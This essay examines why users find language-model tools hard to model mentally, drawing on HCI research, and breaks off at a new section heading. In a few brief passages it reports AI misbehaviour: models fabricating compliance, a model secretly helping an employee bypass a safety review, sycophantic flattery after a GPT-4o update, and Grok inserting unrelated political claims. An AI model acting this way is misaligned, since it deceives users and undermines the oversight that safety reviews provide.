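# Why neural-network language tools are hard for users to model

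## What is a mental model, and what does a user of a language tool need one for?

A mental model is a person's internal idea of how a system works and what it will do. Software users rely on mental models to plan their next step, make sense of surprising results and notice when something has gone wrong. Researchers in human-computer interaction have worked with the concept since the early 1980s, and more recently have applied it to tools such as ChatGPT. These tools are built on language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use them to write, summarise, translate and program. Several researchers argue that users find it unusually hard to form mental models of these tools because they cannot see the rules behind the responses, small changes of wording can change the answer, and they do not know what the language model learned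 from.

### Mental models and conceptual models

According to AURA Lab's *Mental models*, a university reference page, Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind uses a small-scale model of reality to anticipate events. Forty years later, Philip Johnson-Laird argued that people reason by building and manipulating models of a situation rather than by applying formal logic. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman applied the idea to how people understand machines.

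In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), Norman wrote that people form internal models of the things they interact with, and that these models provide "predictive and explanatory power". He distinguished four things that people tend to confuse when they use the term. The target system is the device or program. A conceptual model is an account of that system created by designers, teachers or engineers, and it should be accurate, consistent and complete. A mental model is what the user has in mind. It develops through use and is usually wrong in places, but it only has to work well enough for the user to get a result. Finally, researchers who study users form their own description of what they think the user believes.

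Norman's evidence came partly from watching people do arithmetic on pocket calculators while they thought aloud. All were reasonably experienced with the machines, but they still pressed the CLEAR button several times before each problem, even on calculators that needed no clearing. One woman wrote partial results on paper because she was unsure whether clearing the display would also clear the memory. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people confuse similar devices, and that they keep "superstitious" habits they know are unnecessary. These habits were still useful, because an extra press of CLEAR takes almost no effort and saves the user from remembering what each calculator needs.

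Mayer and Bayman had found something similar in 1981, in a study described in *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a 1987 report of the US National Research Council. They asked students to predict what a calculator would do after a given sequence of key presses. All the students had used calculators before, yet some expected the machine to calculate as soon as they pressed a number, others when they pressed an operation such as plus, and others only when they pressed equals. So even experienced users can have poor mental models of a device that has a few dozen keys and does the same thing every time. A claim that language tools are unusually hard to model therefore needs evidence of a difficulty beyond this ordinary one.

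People rarely build a mental model from nothing. The 1987 report also describes how many new users of word processors took the program for a kind of typewriter. The comparison helped them with the letter keys but misled them about the return key, which behaves differently on a computer. In *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) argue that users similarly bring to generative AI the expectations they formed with predictable software and with human colleagues, and that neither set of expectations describes it accurately.

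### Functional and structural models

Mental models differ in how much they include about the way a system works. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, describe a novice who believes that a computer displays whatever she types and remembers it once she presses "save". She can predict that switching the computer off before saving will lose her work. She has a functional model, which means she knows how to use the system but not how it works in detail. A structural model also covers how and why the system works. Someone with a structural model would know that unsaved text is held in memory that empties when the power goes off, and might therefore guess that a program that copies its memory to disk every few minutes could recover most of the lost page.

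UC Irvine's course notes *Mental models* sum up the usual view that functional models suit everyday use, while structural models help when something breaks down but are seldom acquired from use alone. An experiment by Halasz and Moran, summarised in the 1987 report, fits this view. They taught one group of students step-by-step sequences for using a calculator and taught another group about its internal registers and stacks. Both groups did equally well on standard problems, but the second group did better on new ones. This pattern may not carry over to language tools. In *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), participants who were told how an AI writing assistant works left more grammatical errors in their letters than those who were told only how to use it.

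### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, described using any machine as crossing two gaps. A person's goals are psychological ("this heading should stand out"), while the machine has physical controls and states. The gulf of execution is the distance from the goal to an action that the machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the distance from what the machine displays to a judgement about whether the goal has been met.

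Norman divided an action into seven approximate stages, and a writer who makes a heading bold in a word processor goes through all of them in a second or two. She has a goal (the heading should stand out) and forms an intention (make it bold). She works out the actions (select the line and click the button marked B) and carries them out. Then she sees that the letters have changed, interprets the change as bold type, and judges whether the heading now stands out enough.

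She uses her mental model mostly in the middle of this sequence, because she can run it before she touches anything. It lets her predict that the letters will thicken, the words will stay the same and the paragraph below will not move much. She also expects a second click to undo the change, and the button to do the same thing tomorrow. If the whole page turned bold, she would know at once that something had gone wrong, and would probably guess that she had selected too much.

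This used to be harder. In Norman's 1986 example, a letter-writer who wanted block paragraphs instead of indented ones had to open the source file, replace each ".pp" code with ".sp", run a formatting program and print the letter to see the result. Designers made the task easy with a labelled button, which brings the action closer to the intention, and a screen that shows the finished page, which lets the user judge the result easily.

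In Norman's account, designers can convey their conceptual model to users only through the "system image", which is everything users meet in the product, including its buttons, displays, error messages and manual. Users build their own model from this image, and if it is clear and consistent, their model has a good chance of matching the designer's. Familiar metaphors help, and *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) gives the word processor's blank page and clipboard as examples. Norman thought a model was far easier to convey for specialised tools than for general ones. A spreadsheet, for example, serves accountants and budget planners who already think in rows and columns. He wrote that the designer's task becomes "complex, perhaps undoable" for a general-purpose system with almost unlimited users and powers, such as an operating system or programming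 language.

A language tool is more general than either, and its system image is often little more than an empty text box. Subramonyam and colleagues argue that it nonetheless narrows the gulf of execution, since users can type their intention in ordinary words instead of finding the right command. The gulf of evaluation may widen, because the output comes from a probabilistic process and is harder to interpret and check. They also propose a gulf of envisioning, which is the difficulty of foreseeing what a given request will produce.

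### How a language model produces an answer

Developers first pretrain a language tool's neural network on a very large body of text. At each point in the text, the network predicts the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a fragment of a word), and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, to make the word that actually came next a little more probable. Nobody writes rules for grammar or for how to summarise. Any ability the network has in these areas comes from the adjusted numbers, and nobody can look it up there like a rule in a manual.

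Pretraining produces a system that continues text, which is not quite the same as answering requests. Developers therefore train it further on human feedback. People write example answers, or compare two answers and mark the better one, and the developers adjust the network to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. This later training strongly influences how long answers are, how confident they sound and which requests the tool refuses. The pretraining text and the human feedback together make up the training data.

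The text a user gives the finished model is called the prompt. The model usually also receives a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company behind the product that most users never see. These instructions may set the tone, limit the length of answers or rule out certain subjects. The model also receives the earlier messages in the conversation. It uses all of this text to compute a probability for every possible next word. A program then picks one of these words partly at random, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation with the longer text. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before they answer, produce both the steps and the answer in the same word-by-word way.

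Small amounts of chance at each word add up over a page. Suppose that at every step the most likely word has a probability of 99.5 percent. Two runs from the same prompt will then choose the same word at any one step about 99 percent of the time, but the chance that they agree throughout a 500-word page is 0.99 to the power of 500, which is less than 1 percent. Once two runs differ, each continues from its own text, so a different word early on can change which points appear later.

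### Cutting two pages to one

Now suppose the same writer asks a language tool to cut a two-page memo to one page. The memo proposes a new supplier, gives a price and a delivery date, and mentions near the end that the legal department has not yet approved the contract. A word processor's command for shrinking a document onto one page is easy to predict because it makes the type smaller and leaves the words alone. She has more to predict when she asks the language tool to shorten the memo.

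A user who asks a language tool to "cut this to one page" needs to know what it will keep. Her request doesn't specify what matters, and only one of perhaps forty sentences in her document expresses a reservation about a contract. Whether that sentence survives depends on patterns the model picked up in training, the system prompt and how she phrased the request. If she expects the tool to drop such remarks, she can ask it to keep all reservations, but she has no reason to ask if she takes it for a careful colleague who knows that the board must hear about the contract.

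She also needs to know what the tool may make up. The model writes a new text based on the old one, so it can change a date or turn "we hope to deliver in May" into "delivery is in May". A user who expects it only to cut sentences, as an editor might, will check the short version for gaps but not for additions.

If she dislikes the result and sends the same request again in a new conversation, she will probably get a different page, perhaps with the reservation back in and the price gone. If she asks again in the same conversation, the model also receives the first short version and may stay close to it. Someone who learned from the bold button that the same action gives the same result may conclude from one bad answer that the tool cannot do the job, or from one good answer that it always will.

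A structural model would answer only some of these questions. If she knows that the tool samples word by word, she has reason to expect variation and to compare the figures with the original. But she could learn whether this particular tool tends to drop legal reservations only from experience with it or from someone else's tests. A wrong model can do more harm when a tool acts on the user's files instead of only returning text. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a proposal for a research workshop, describes a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read files listed in .gitignore, the list of files that a version-control program should skip. If that belief is wrong, the programmer may unknowingly send confidential data to an outside company.

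### How researchers find out what users believe

Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly, so they have to elicit it. In the workshop proposal, Sanchez and colleagues sort elicitation methods into four families. Researchers can ask questions in interviews or open-ended surveys. They can have participants think aloud as they work, as Norman's calculator users did, or teach the system back to the researcher. They can ask for structured judgements, such as ratings of one's own understanding or predictions of what the system will do next. They can also have participants make something, such as by drawing how a voice assistant works or sorting cards into groups.

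Many studies then turn what people said into a score. Kulesza and colleagues played recommended songs to 17 participants, asked after each song why the system had chosen it, and gave a questionnaire at the end. A participant's score was the number of correct statements minus incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. Such a score measures how well people can describe a system, which may differ from how well they can predict it. A deeper weakness of self-report is that, according to the 1987 report, most of the evidence that people hold mental models at all came from users' own accounts, which may be rationalisations after the fact.

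Studies of people's mental models of AI systems are hard to compare, and the literature has grown quickly. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 empirical studies that elicited such models. Some evaluate how well users understand one particular system, while others probe lay theories about a whole class of systems, so a finding about "mental models" may concern AI in general or one version of one product. Many studies describe users who understand AI by analogy or as something like a person, which goes beyond the classic division into functional and structural models. The choice of method depended more on the type of system and the customs of each research community than on any theory of what a mental model is. Sanchez and colleagues also note that researchers often use "mental model" interchangeably with "folk theory", an informal explanation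 that lay users develop for how a system works.

The method researchers use to assess users' mental models can greatly affect their findings, as the memo example shows. One user, asked how the tool shortens a text, may answer that it picks out the most important sentences. Researchers using interviews would mark this explanation of the mechanism wrong, yet he may predict quite well that the shortened memo will keep the proposal and the price. Another user may explain sampling correctly but have no idea which paragraph the tool will cut. Researchers using interviews would rank these two people in the opposite order from researchers testing predictions.

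*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), a paper on how to evaluate AI systems that explain their decisions, cites work from 2001 and 2003 as sufficient evidence that different elicitation methods can converge. It does not claim that they usually do, and the work it cites long predates the current tools. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, see promise in combining methods by having participants first predict what the system will do and then explain their predictions in an interview. The prediction step needs care when a tool may answer the same request differently each time. If a participant says "it will probably keep the price", one answer cannot show whether that is right, so the researcher has to run the request many times to learn how often the tool keeps the price.

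## What is the argument that these tools are unusually hard to model?

People mostly learn what a device will do by trying something, looking at the result and revising their idea of the device. The argument is that language tools are unusually hard to model because they weaken all the conditions that make this kind of learning work.

### How trial and error teaches a system

Bhat, Shrivastava and Guo (2023), in *Approach Intelligent Writing Assistants Usability with Seven Stages of Action*, treated Norman's seven stages as a loop and applied them to writing with a language model. Their example is a user who wants to write a tutorial on drawing charts with matplotlib, a Python library. She divides the job into parts, asks for a piece of code with an explanation, reads the response and checks it, for instance by running the code. What she notices changes her idea of what the tool can do, which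 guides her next prompt. She notices more if she already knows matplotlib, because she can spot faults that a beginner would miss.

She can learn from this loop only if the system's rules stay the same between attempts. Similar actions also have to give similar results, or what she learns from one attempt will not carry over to another. Finally, she needs a way to find the limits of the system's abilities and knowledge, so that she can tell her own mistakes from things the system cannot do.

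A word processor meets these conditions fairly well. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of chat logs, describes how people who use graphical programs learn the visible "rules of the game" from menus and from on-screen objects that they can change and restore step by step. A chat box doesn't give users these ways to learn how it works.

Language tools fall short on each condition for a different reason. Users cannot see the adjusted numbers or the system prompt behind an answer, and the company can change either while the screen looks the same. Two prompts that mean the same thing can get different answers, which *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) attributes to developers training these models on language and not on ideas. The limits are also hard to find. Saßmannshausen and Wagener compare asking for a poem in Spanish, which language models handle well, with asking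 for one of exactly 25 words, which they rated as a weakness. A user cannot tell from the two requests that one is much harder. Models that write out intermediate steps can count words as they draft, so the limit has probably moved since, and a user who learned it would now have to unlearn it.

### One failed request, four possible causes

Suppose a tenant lives in a city that sets a limit on rent increases each year. She names the city and asks a language tool whether her landlord can raise her rent by 9 percent. She wants a yes or a no, but the tool gives her a paragraph explaining that rules vary and that she should contact a housing office.

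This may be because the company wrote an instruction against specific legal advice into the system prompt, or because the people who rated answers during training preferred cautious ones on legal questions. Her wording may also be responsible, because she asked what her landlord can do, and a question about this year's limit might have produced the figure. The model may lack the figure if the city announced it after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Or it may be chance, and most runs of the same prompt would have given her a straight answer.

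She sees the same paragraph whichever of the four causes is responsible, but each calls for a different response. If a rule blocked the answer, she should look elsewhere. If the wording was at fault, she should rephrase. If the model lacks the figure, she can paste in the city's notice. If she was unlucky, she only has to ask again.

By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, she can learn little about the cause from one failure. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it was more likely under that explanation. If, for illustration, she considers the four causes equally likely at first, the evasive answer might appear 95 percent of the time if a rule were at work, 90 percent if the knowledge were missing, 80 percent if the wording were at fault, and 30 percent if the tool usually answers this prompt well. After one failure, the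 probabilities become 32 percent for a rule, 31 for missing knowledge, 27 for wording and 10 for chance. If she sends the same prompt in a new conversation and gets another evasive answer, they become 37, 33, 26 and 4 percent, so repeating the prompt nearly rules out chance but does little to distinguish the other three causes.

To learn more she has to change the prompt, which changes several things at once. She might ask for last year's limit, which the training data is more likely to contain. If she gets a number, she has some evidence that no rule blocks legal questions and that the model lacks this year's figure. But her new question also asks directly for a limit, so the better wording could explain the success just as well. To separate the causes, she would have to run several versions of the question several times each, which takes longer than calling the housing office. Many tools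 can now search the web, so the tool may also have skipped the search or found the wrong page.

A user doesn't have this problem when a bold button does nothing. She can click again to rule out chance and look at the page to see whether she selected any text.

The tool's reply sometimes helps users work out what went wrong. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined real conversations in which users asked a chatbot for something it could not do, and found that the models responded in five ways: they refused, answered with qualifications, steered the user to a different task, fabricated compliance, or attempted the task without mentioning any limitation. Users can learn from a refusal that there is an obstacle, but fabricated compliance hides it. The study also describes how hard it is to tell from a transcript whether users learned anything, because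 someone who ends a conversation may have got what they wanted or given up.

People's existing ideas also affect what they conclude from a strange answer. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, who found that people with a computer science background or long experience of language models treated a nonsensical answer as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had acted of its own accord, and found the answer uncanny.

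### Who has made the argument

Part of the argument predates ChatGPT and concerns designers rather than users. In *Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design*, Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues (2020) asked what sets AI apart from the other complicated technology designers work with. Drawing on their own case studies of design projects, practitioners and teaching, they named two sources of difficulty. Capability uncertainty is doubt about what a system can do and how well. Output complexity is the complexity of what it might produce.

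Yang and colleagues sorted AI systems into four levels of design difficulty. Face detection belongs to the easiest level because it learns from a self-contained set of data and gives a small, fixed set of outputs. They found that it poses no particular challenge to designers, so on this account learning from data does not by itself make a system hard to design for. Search engines, ranked news feeds and automatic email replies belong to the hardest level because they keep learning after release and produce open-ended outputs. Yang's dissertation, *Profiling Artificial Intelligence as a Material for User Experience Design* (2020), uses systems that generate text for authors as its example of this level.

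The framework needs some adjustment to apply to users of language tools. For designers, capability uncertainty is greatest while they are working out what a technology might be good for, and it shrinks once they have a working system. Users of a general-purpose language tool have a working system from the start, but they still have to judge whether it can do each new task, so some of that early uncertainty remains. The framework's hardest level also fits language tools only partly. A language model's internal numbers stay fixed between updates, so, as Saßmannshausen and Wagener point out, the model does not learn immediately from what users tell it.

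Gero (2023), in *AI and the Writer*, says of writing tools that the abilities and limits of systems built on neural networks are "difficult to define or explain, even for experts", and that users of large language models have to keep updating their idea of what the system can do. This claim comes from a chapter on future research and is not one of her findings. She supports it with an earlier experiment of hers in which people who played a collaborative game with an AI partner needed many rounds to form a more accurate model of it. Gero also argues that a model trained on text from the web has a particular viewpoint, typically white, western and male, although researchers often describe language models as general-purpose. She says users need to know about this viewpoint to form a good mental model.

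The fullest account of the user's side is the gulf of envisioning, which Subramonyam and colleagues divide into three gaps. Their example is asking a language model to write a toast for a friend called Taylor. The capability gap is the difficulty of turning this goal into a task the model can do well, which means deciding what the toast should cover, how long it should be and what it should leave out. The instruction gap is the difficulty of putting those decisions into words, since people accept many phrasings of the same idea, but a slight change in wording can give a very different output from a model. The intentionality gap is the difficulty of judging the output. Someone who typed only "Write a toast for Taylor" never planned the speech, so she has no standard of her own to judge it by and may accept whatever she gets.

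Subramonyam and colleagues distinguish the intentionality gap from Norman's gulf of evaluation, which arises when a display is hard to interpret. With the intentionality gap, the toast may be clear, but the user has not worked out what she wants. This part of the difficulty is not really about modelling the tool, because she could predict every sentence of the toast and still not know whether it suits Taylor. Subramonyam and colleagues give theoretical reasons to expect difficulty, supported by an analysis of existing interfaces, but they do not measure it.

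Hoefer (2025), in *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development*, names three traits that make mental models harder to form: uncertainty, natural language interaction and dynamism. Uncertainty means that similar requests may produce different outputs, so users find fewer patterns to learn from. Natural language interaction encourages users to credit the system with human qualities it lacks. Dynamism means that the system changes over time, for example when a company replaces the underlying model but keeps the same interface. As evidence, Hoefer cites research by Moran on users of assistants such as Siri and Alexa, who decided early on that the assistants were poor and did not test them further after they improved.

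Hoefer also applies the argument to the people who build the tools. Designers of conventional software know how their system works, but designers of a product built on a language model often do not know what data the model learned from. Even when the developer publishes the model, nobody can fully trace how it arrives at an answer. The designers therefore cannot give users a full understanding of how the product works.

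These lists overlap with the three barriers of hidden rules, wording and unknown training data, but none matches them exactly. Subramonyam and colleagues treat wording as a separate obstacle, while Hoefer discusses variation between similar requests in general. Hoefer cites undisclosed training data as one reason the system is opaque, and Gero treats it as a source of slant. Yang and colleagues' two sources of difficulty include neither wording nor training data. Hoefer also stresses human-like language and change over time, which fall outside the three barriers. Sanchez and colleagues add in their 2026 workshop proposal that newer systems increasingly act on users' behalf across files, applications and the web, so users have to predict what a tool will do as well as what it will write.

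### Opaque machines that cause no trouble

People use many machines they do not understand, and this rarely bothers them. *How to Manage Output Uncertainty* (Zhang and Hußmann, 2021) gives the example of a car's brakes. Few drivers could explain how brakes work, but they know that the car will slow when they press the pedal. Zhang and Hußmann argue that the real problem with AI is output uncertainty, meaning that users cannot be sure whether a particular output is correct.

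They support this with an example of a transparent system that still causes trouble. A program sorts email by a few simple rules about senders and keywords. The user can read all the rules and work out why each message ended up where it did. But such simple rules are unlikely to sort the messages as she would, so she still has to check the folders for mistakes.

Zhang and Hußmann accept that opacity contributes to output uncertainty, so their objection modifies the argument but does not refute it. If the company published its system prompt, the tenant could check whether an instruction had blocked her answer, but she would still not know whether the figure in the next answer was right. Users of earlier systems could not see the rules either, so it is more useful to compare how well users of those systems and of language tools can tell good results from bad ones.

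### Feeds, voice assistants and search engines

A hidden rule can be harder to notice in Facebook's News Feed than in a language tool, whose users at least know that a machine produced the answer. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 25 of them (62.5 percent) did not know that an algorithm chose which posts they saw. These users thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. Some participants had believed that a friend was keeping posts from them because the two were not close, and realised they were wrong when the researchers showed them everything their friends had posted.

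Most of the 15 who knew about the algorithm had worked it out by comparison. Twelve had noticed that they saw far more posts from some friends than from others. All 15 had tried to adjust their feed with Facebook's settings. They included all seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group, where Facebook showed them how many people each post reached. How long people had been on Facebook made no difference. Active use therefore went together with awareness, but the study cannot show which came first. People who already suspected a filter may have been more inclined to try the settings. Eslami and colleagues also describe a few users who compared their feed with their friends' own pages and found posts missing. The tenant has nothing similar inside the language tool to check her answer against.

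People also readily form theories about hidden systems. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) collected metaphors for the Facebook and Twitter feeds from 3,375 people and used further surveys to group them into folk theories. *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, an interview study with 40 Facebook users, found ten folk theories about how the feed worked. Participants who used an interface with visible hints about the automation developed theories quickly and made plans based on them. So with opaque systems, forming a theory is less difficult than finding out whether it is right.

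Voice assistants are a closer precedent. For *Like Having a Really bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 regular users of Siri, Google Now and Cortana between November 2014 and February 2015. Half said they did not know what their assistant could do, and one found its abilities "so broad that I just feel lost". All 14 had changed how they spoke to their assistant, for example by dropping words, speaking more slowly or altering their accent. Most did not know whether it learned from them. Users were thus already struggling with unknown abilities, sensitivity to wording and doubt about change over time years before ChatGPT.

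Much like the tenant, these users also had trouble finding the cause of a failure. Those with technical knowledge tended to blame the technology, while the others tended to blame themselves, some of whom felt stupid. After the assistant failed repeatedly at an important task, usually two to six times, users settled on a low opinion of it and often used it only for simple jobs such as setting reminders.

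Voice assistants were in one way harder to understand than today's text tools, because speech recognition added a source of error that typed prompts do not have. But their failures were often obvious. An assistant that could not handle a request would often show web search results, and all of Luger and Sellen's participants who encountered this counted it as a failure. A language tool can return a fluent paragraph whether or not it has the right answer. This difference is a better reason to call language tools unusual than hidden rules or sensitivity to wording, which voice assistants shared.

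Search engines also rank results by rules that users cannot see, and different keywords bring up different pages. But people have used them for decades, probably because the results are easier to judge. A search engine lists pages that other people wrote, and the user can see where each came from. If the results are poor, she can usually tell quickly and try other words. A language tool combines everything into one text, often without showing what it relied on.

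Some people understand language tools by analogy with search, which they already know. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), an interview study of ChatGPT users, found participants who pictured a "super searcher" that looked up keywords on the internet or in a database and then combined what it found. Others thought of the process as magic, and only people with technical backgrounds described it as prediction. The super searcher model was mostly wrong for the ChatGPT of 2023 but is partly right for tools that now search the web, so an update to a tool can make a user's model more accurate without the user learning anything.

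These comparisons support a narrower claim than "unusually" suggests. Each barrier has a precedent, and people managed to use the earlier systems anyway. Language tools seem new in having all the barriers at once, accepting almost any request, and failing in ways that look like success. The comparison is informal, since none of these studies tested the same people on old and new systems with the same measure.

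### The case that plain language makes the tools easier

One argument against this view is that users now have less to learn. The letter-writer in Norman's 1986 example could now use one sentence to ask for block paragraphs. Saßmannshausen and Wagener, who stress the difficulties elsewhere, agree that conversation lowers the barrier for people without technical expertise. Users can also correct a poor result without knowing what caused it. The tenant can reply that she wants a number, and if she gets the right one, she doesn't need to choose among the four explanations.

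Correcting as one goes has drawbacks, however. Subramonyam and colleagues note that each round takes time to read and answer, and that people tend to become attached to the first version they see and make small changes when a different approach would serve them better. A successful correction also teaches the user little. If the tenant gets her number after the second message, she still does not know whether her new wording helped or she was luckier the second time.

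Someone who has never used a language tool can also model it on another person, because it answers in sentences. Subramonyam and colleagues discuss the proposal that people treat language models as if they were human. This is sensible advice in many situations, because a user who briefs the tool like a new assistant, explaining who the readers are and how long the text should be, gives it more to work with than one who types three keywords. Hoefer's study of a voice-controlled calendar offers some support. The computer science students were the most cautious participants, while people with less technical experience spoke to it more as they would to a friend, and the system generally handled long, natural accounts well.

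Language tools are harder to model than people in some important ways. Someone who wants help with Taylor's toast can ask a friend who knows Taylor, and she has a fair idea of what that friend knows. Gero interviewed 20 creative writers and found that they built detailed models of the people who gave them feedback. For example, a writer might discount a friend's complaint that a story is slow if that friend always prefers action. This knowledge comes from knowing one person for a long time. A user can become familiar with a language tool too, but the company may replace the model behind it without her noticing. A human helper will also usually treat two phrasings of the same request alike.

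Luger and Sellen found that the human model misled their less technical participants the most. These participants began with full, natural sentences, expected too much, and grew frustrated when the assistant did not understand. Jokes and playful replies built into the assistants encouraged these expectations. People who used Google Now, which they saw as search by voice, expected less of it and judged its strengths more accurately. Current language tools handle full sentences far better, so the human model now predicts their behavior correctly much more often. That may make its remaining errors harder to catch, because a user whose model has worked a hundred times has little reason to doubt it.

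Designers can influence which model people borrow. Gero describes research in which participants who talked to the same chatbot judged its abilities very differently depending on whether the researchers had likened it to a toddler or a trained professional. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that interfaces should make the differences between people and language models as noticeable as the similarities, through their design as well as through explanations. One of its examples is a music generator inside a boombox, which composes music to match a person's dancing and which people treat as an object instead of a companion. A familiar object suits a system with one job, but it is harder to find one that would show people what to expect from a tool they use for toasts, computer code and questions about their rent.

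## Why can users not work out the rules by which the tool responds?

The tenant who got an evasive answer about her rent could not tell whether a rule had caused it. With most older software, someone could have told her, because a programmer had written the rule down. Much of what a language tool does follows no written rule, and the company that sells it usually hides a good part of the rules that were written.

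### Behaviour that nobody wrote

Training produces a model's abilities by adjusting numbers, so its developers, like its users, learn what it does largely by trying it. Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, call this "capability unpredictability", meaning that even a model's creators cannot fully anticipate what it can do until they see how it handles a given input.

Finding a single rule can take a series of experiments. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, to explain an animation script containing a function, randomNum(max, min), that returns a random whole number. In 26 of 30 runs, Gemma's answer gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the arithmetic gives 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic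 alone, the mistake appeared in 1 run of 30. The original names, which suggest a range, had evidently influenced the answer more than the calculation had. Nobody at Google wrote a rule to that effect, and a programmer reading the wrong answer would have little reason to suspect one.

Karvonen and colleagues automated the search for what causes a model's behaviour. An AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, proposes causes, and tests each by editing the prompt and counting how often the behaviour recurs. One investigation takes 5 to 15 experiments and costs one or two dollars. Some behaviour has no cause that anyone can state, as when a trivial rewording gives the heroine of a story a different name, and the researchers filtered such cases out of their main tests. They also tried three tools for reading the activity inside the network. None helped another AI system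 predict whether a prompt edit would change the behaviour any better than it could from the conversation alone. The tools usually picked up the relevant concepts but almost never showed that one caused the other. Even people with full access to a model's internal numbers may therefore do better to change the prompt and run it again. Any user can do this too, but few have the patience to repeat it thirty times.

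### Instructions the user never sees

Companies add written instructions on top of the learned behaviour, mostly in the system prompt, and these can have effects the companies probably did not intend. In one case that Karvonen and colleagues investigated, a model made up a file name instead of pointing out that the file was missing. The cause was an instruction in the system prompt to respond with "NO other text", and without it the model flagged the missing file. In another case, a model helped an employee get round a safety review in secret, which the researchers traced to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". Neither instruction mentions files or safety reviews, so reading the system prompt would have given a user a clue afterwards but would hardly have let her predict either outcome.

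The best-documented account of how users experience hidden instructions is an older study, *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues, 2022). Researchers at Google commissioned 13 published writers to each write a short story with Wordcraft, a text editor built on the company's language model LaMDA. The writers had eight weeks and no tutorial. They kept journals, and the researchers interviewed each of them twice.

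Wordcraft had buttons for continuing a story, rewriting a passage or elaborating on a phrase. Each button sent LaMDA a hidden prompt with a few worked examples of the task, followed by the writer's own text. The prompt for the "elaborate" button contained four invented story snippets, each with a description of something in it. The examples were meant to show LaMDA the format, but their content also affected the results. Several contained the name Sarah, and Wordcraft suggested a character called Sarah for every participant's story. The researchers had also written the examples with fantasy in mind, so the tool worked better for fantasy than for other genres. The writers noticed these effects but could not see the examples that caused them.

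The writers ran into a second hidden limit when their stories grew. LaMDA could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, so when the story and the examples together exceeded that length, the program cut off part of one or the other. One writer remarked that Wordcraft seemed to have a small memory. That was a good functional model, but he could not tell from it that the program might also have dropped the examples that made a button work.

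Participants who knew something about language models coped better because they knew how to adjust their wording to get a different result. They were also frustrated that they could not control more. Participants repeatedly asked to set how random the output was, and to view and edit the actual prompt that Wordcraft sent to the model. Ippolito and colleagues studied only 13 people, and LaMDA is long obsolete. Current models can take in far longer texts, so the truncation would rarely affect a short-story writer now, but tools still add hidden text to the prompt in much the same way.

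Many chat products now also store notes from earlier conversations, or search those conversations, and add what they find to later prompts. Two people who type the same question may therefore send the model different text. If the tenant once asked about tax on behalf of her brother, who lets out a flat, a stored note might lead the tool to answer her rent question as if she were the landlord. A friend who typed the same words would get a different reply, and neither could tell why by comparing their screens. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists memory, users' custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement as layers that affect what people experience but lie outside the company's published rules for the model.

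### Models that change behind the same screen

Users cannot always tell from a product's name which model is answering. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it released several models. The system card, the technical document that accompanied the release, describes a fast model that succeeded GPT-4o, a slower "thinking" model that succeeded o3, and smaller versions of both. In ChatGPT, a program called a router chose between them for each request, based partly on how difficult the request seemed. A user could therefore get a hasty answer to one question and a carefully reasoned answer to the next without knowingly changing anything. The router broke down for part of the first day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

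Claude Fable 5, released by Anthropic in 2026, can be replaced by a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, in the middle of a task if it triggers a safety classifier (a separate program that screens for dangerous content). Fable 5 has the same internal numbers as Anthropic's Mythos 5, and R&D World (2026) found their scores effectively equal except where this fallback occurs. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 and Fable 5 scored 84.3. The difference is small on average, but a user whose task triggers the classifier gets the weaker model for the rest of it.

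Updates can change a tool's manner overnight. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and ChatGPT began to flatter its users and agree with them so readily that the company withdrew the update within days. Someone who had shown it a business plan that week might have taken the praise as a judgement of the plan. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that some failures are hard for users to notice, since they may not recognise that a model has manipulated them. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o that August, the change was obvious, and enough people missed the older model's warmer style that OpenAI restored it for paying customers.

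The system prompt can change quickly. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and started publishing Grok's system prompts.

These cases became public because the changes were conspicuous. Liao and Vaughan note that providers often do not disclose the details of updates, and that a product may combine several models with search engines, filters and other tools. A change to any of these components can change what the product does. A user who notices that her summaries have become shorter since last month cannot easily tell which component is responsible, or whether she is imagining it.

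### The same request twice

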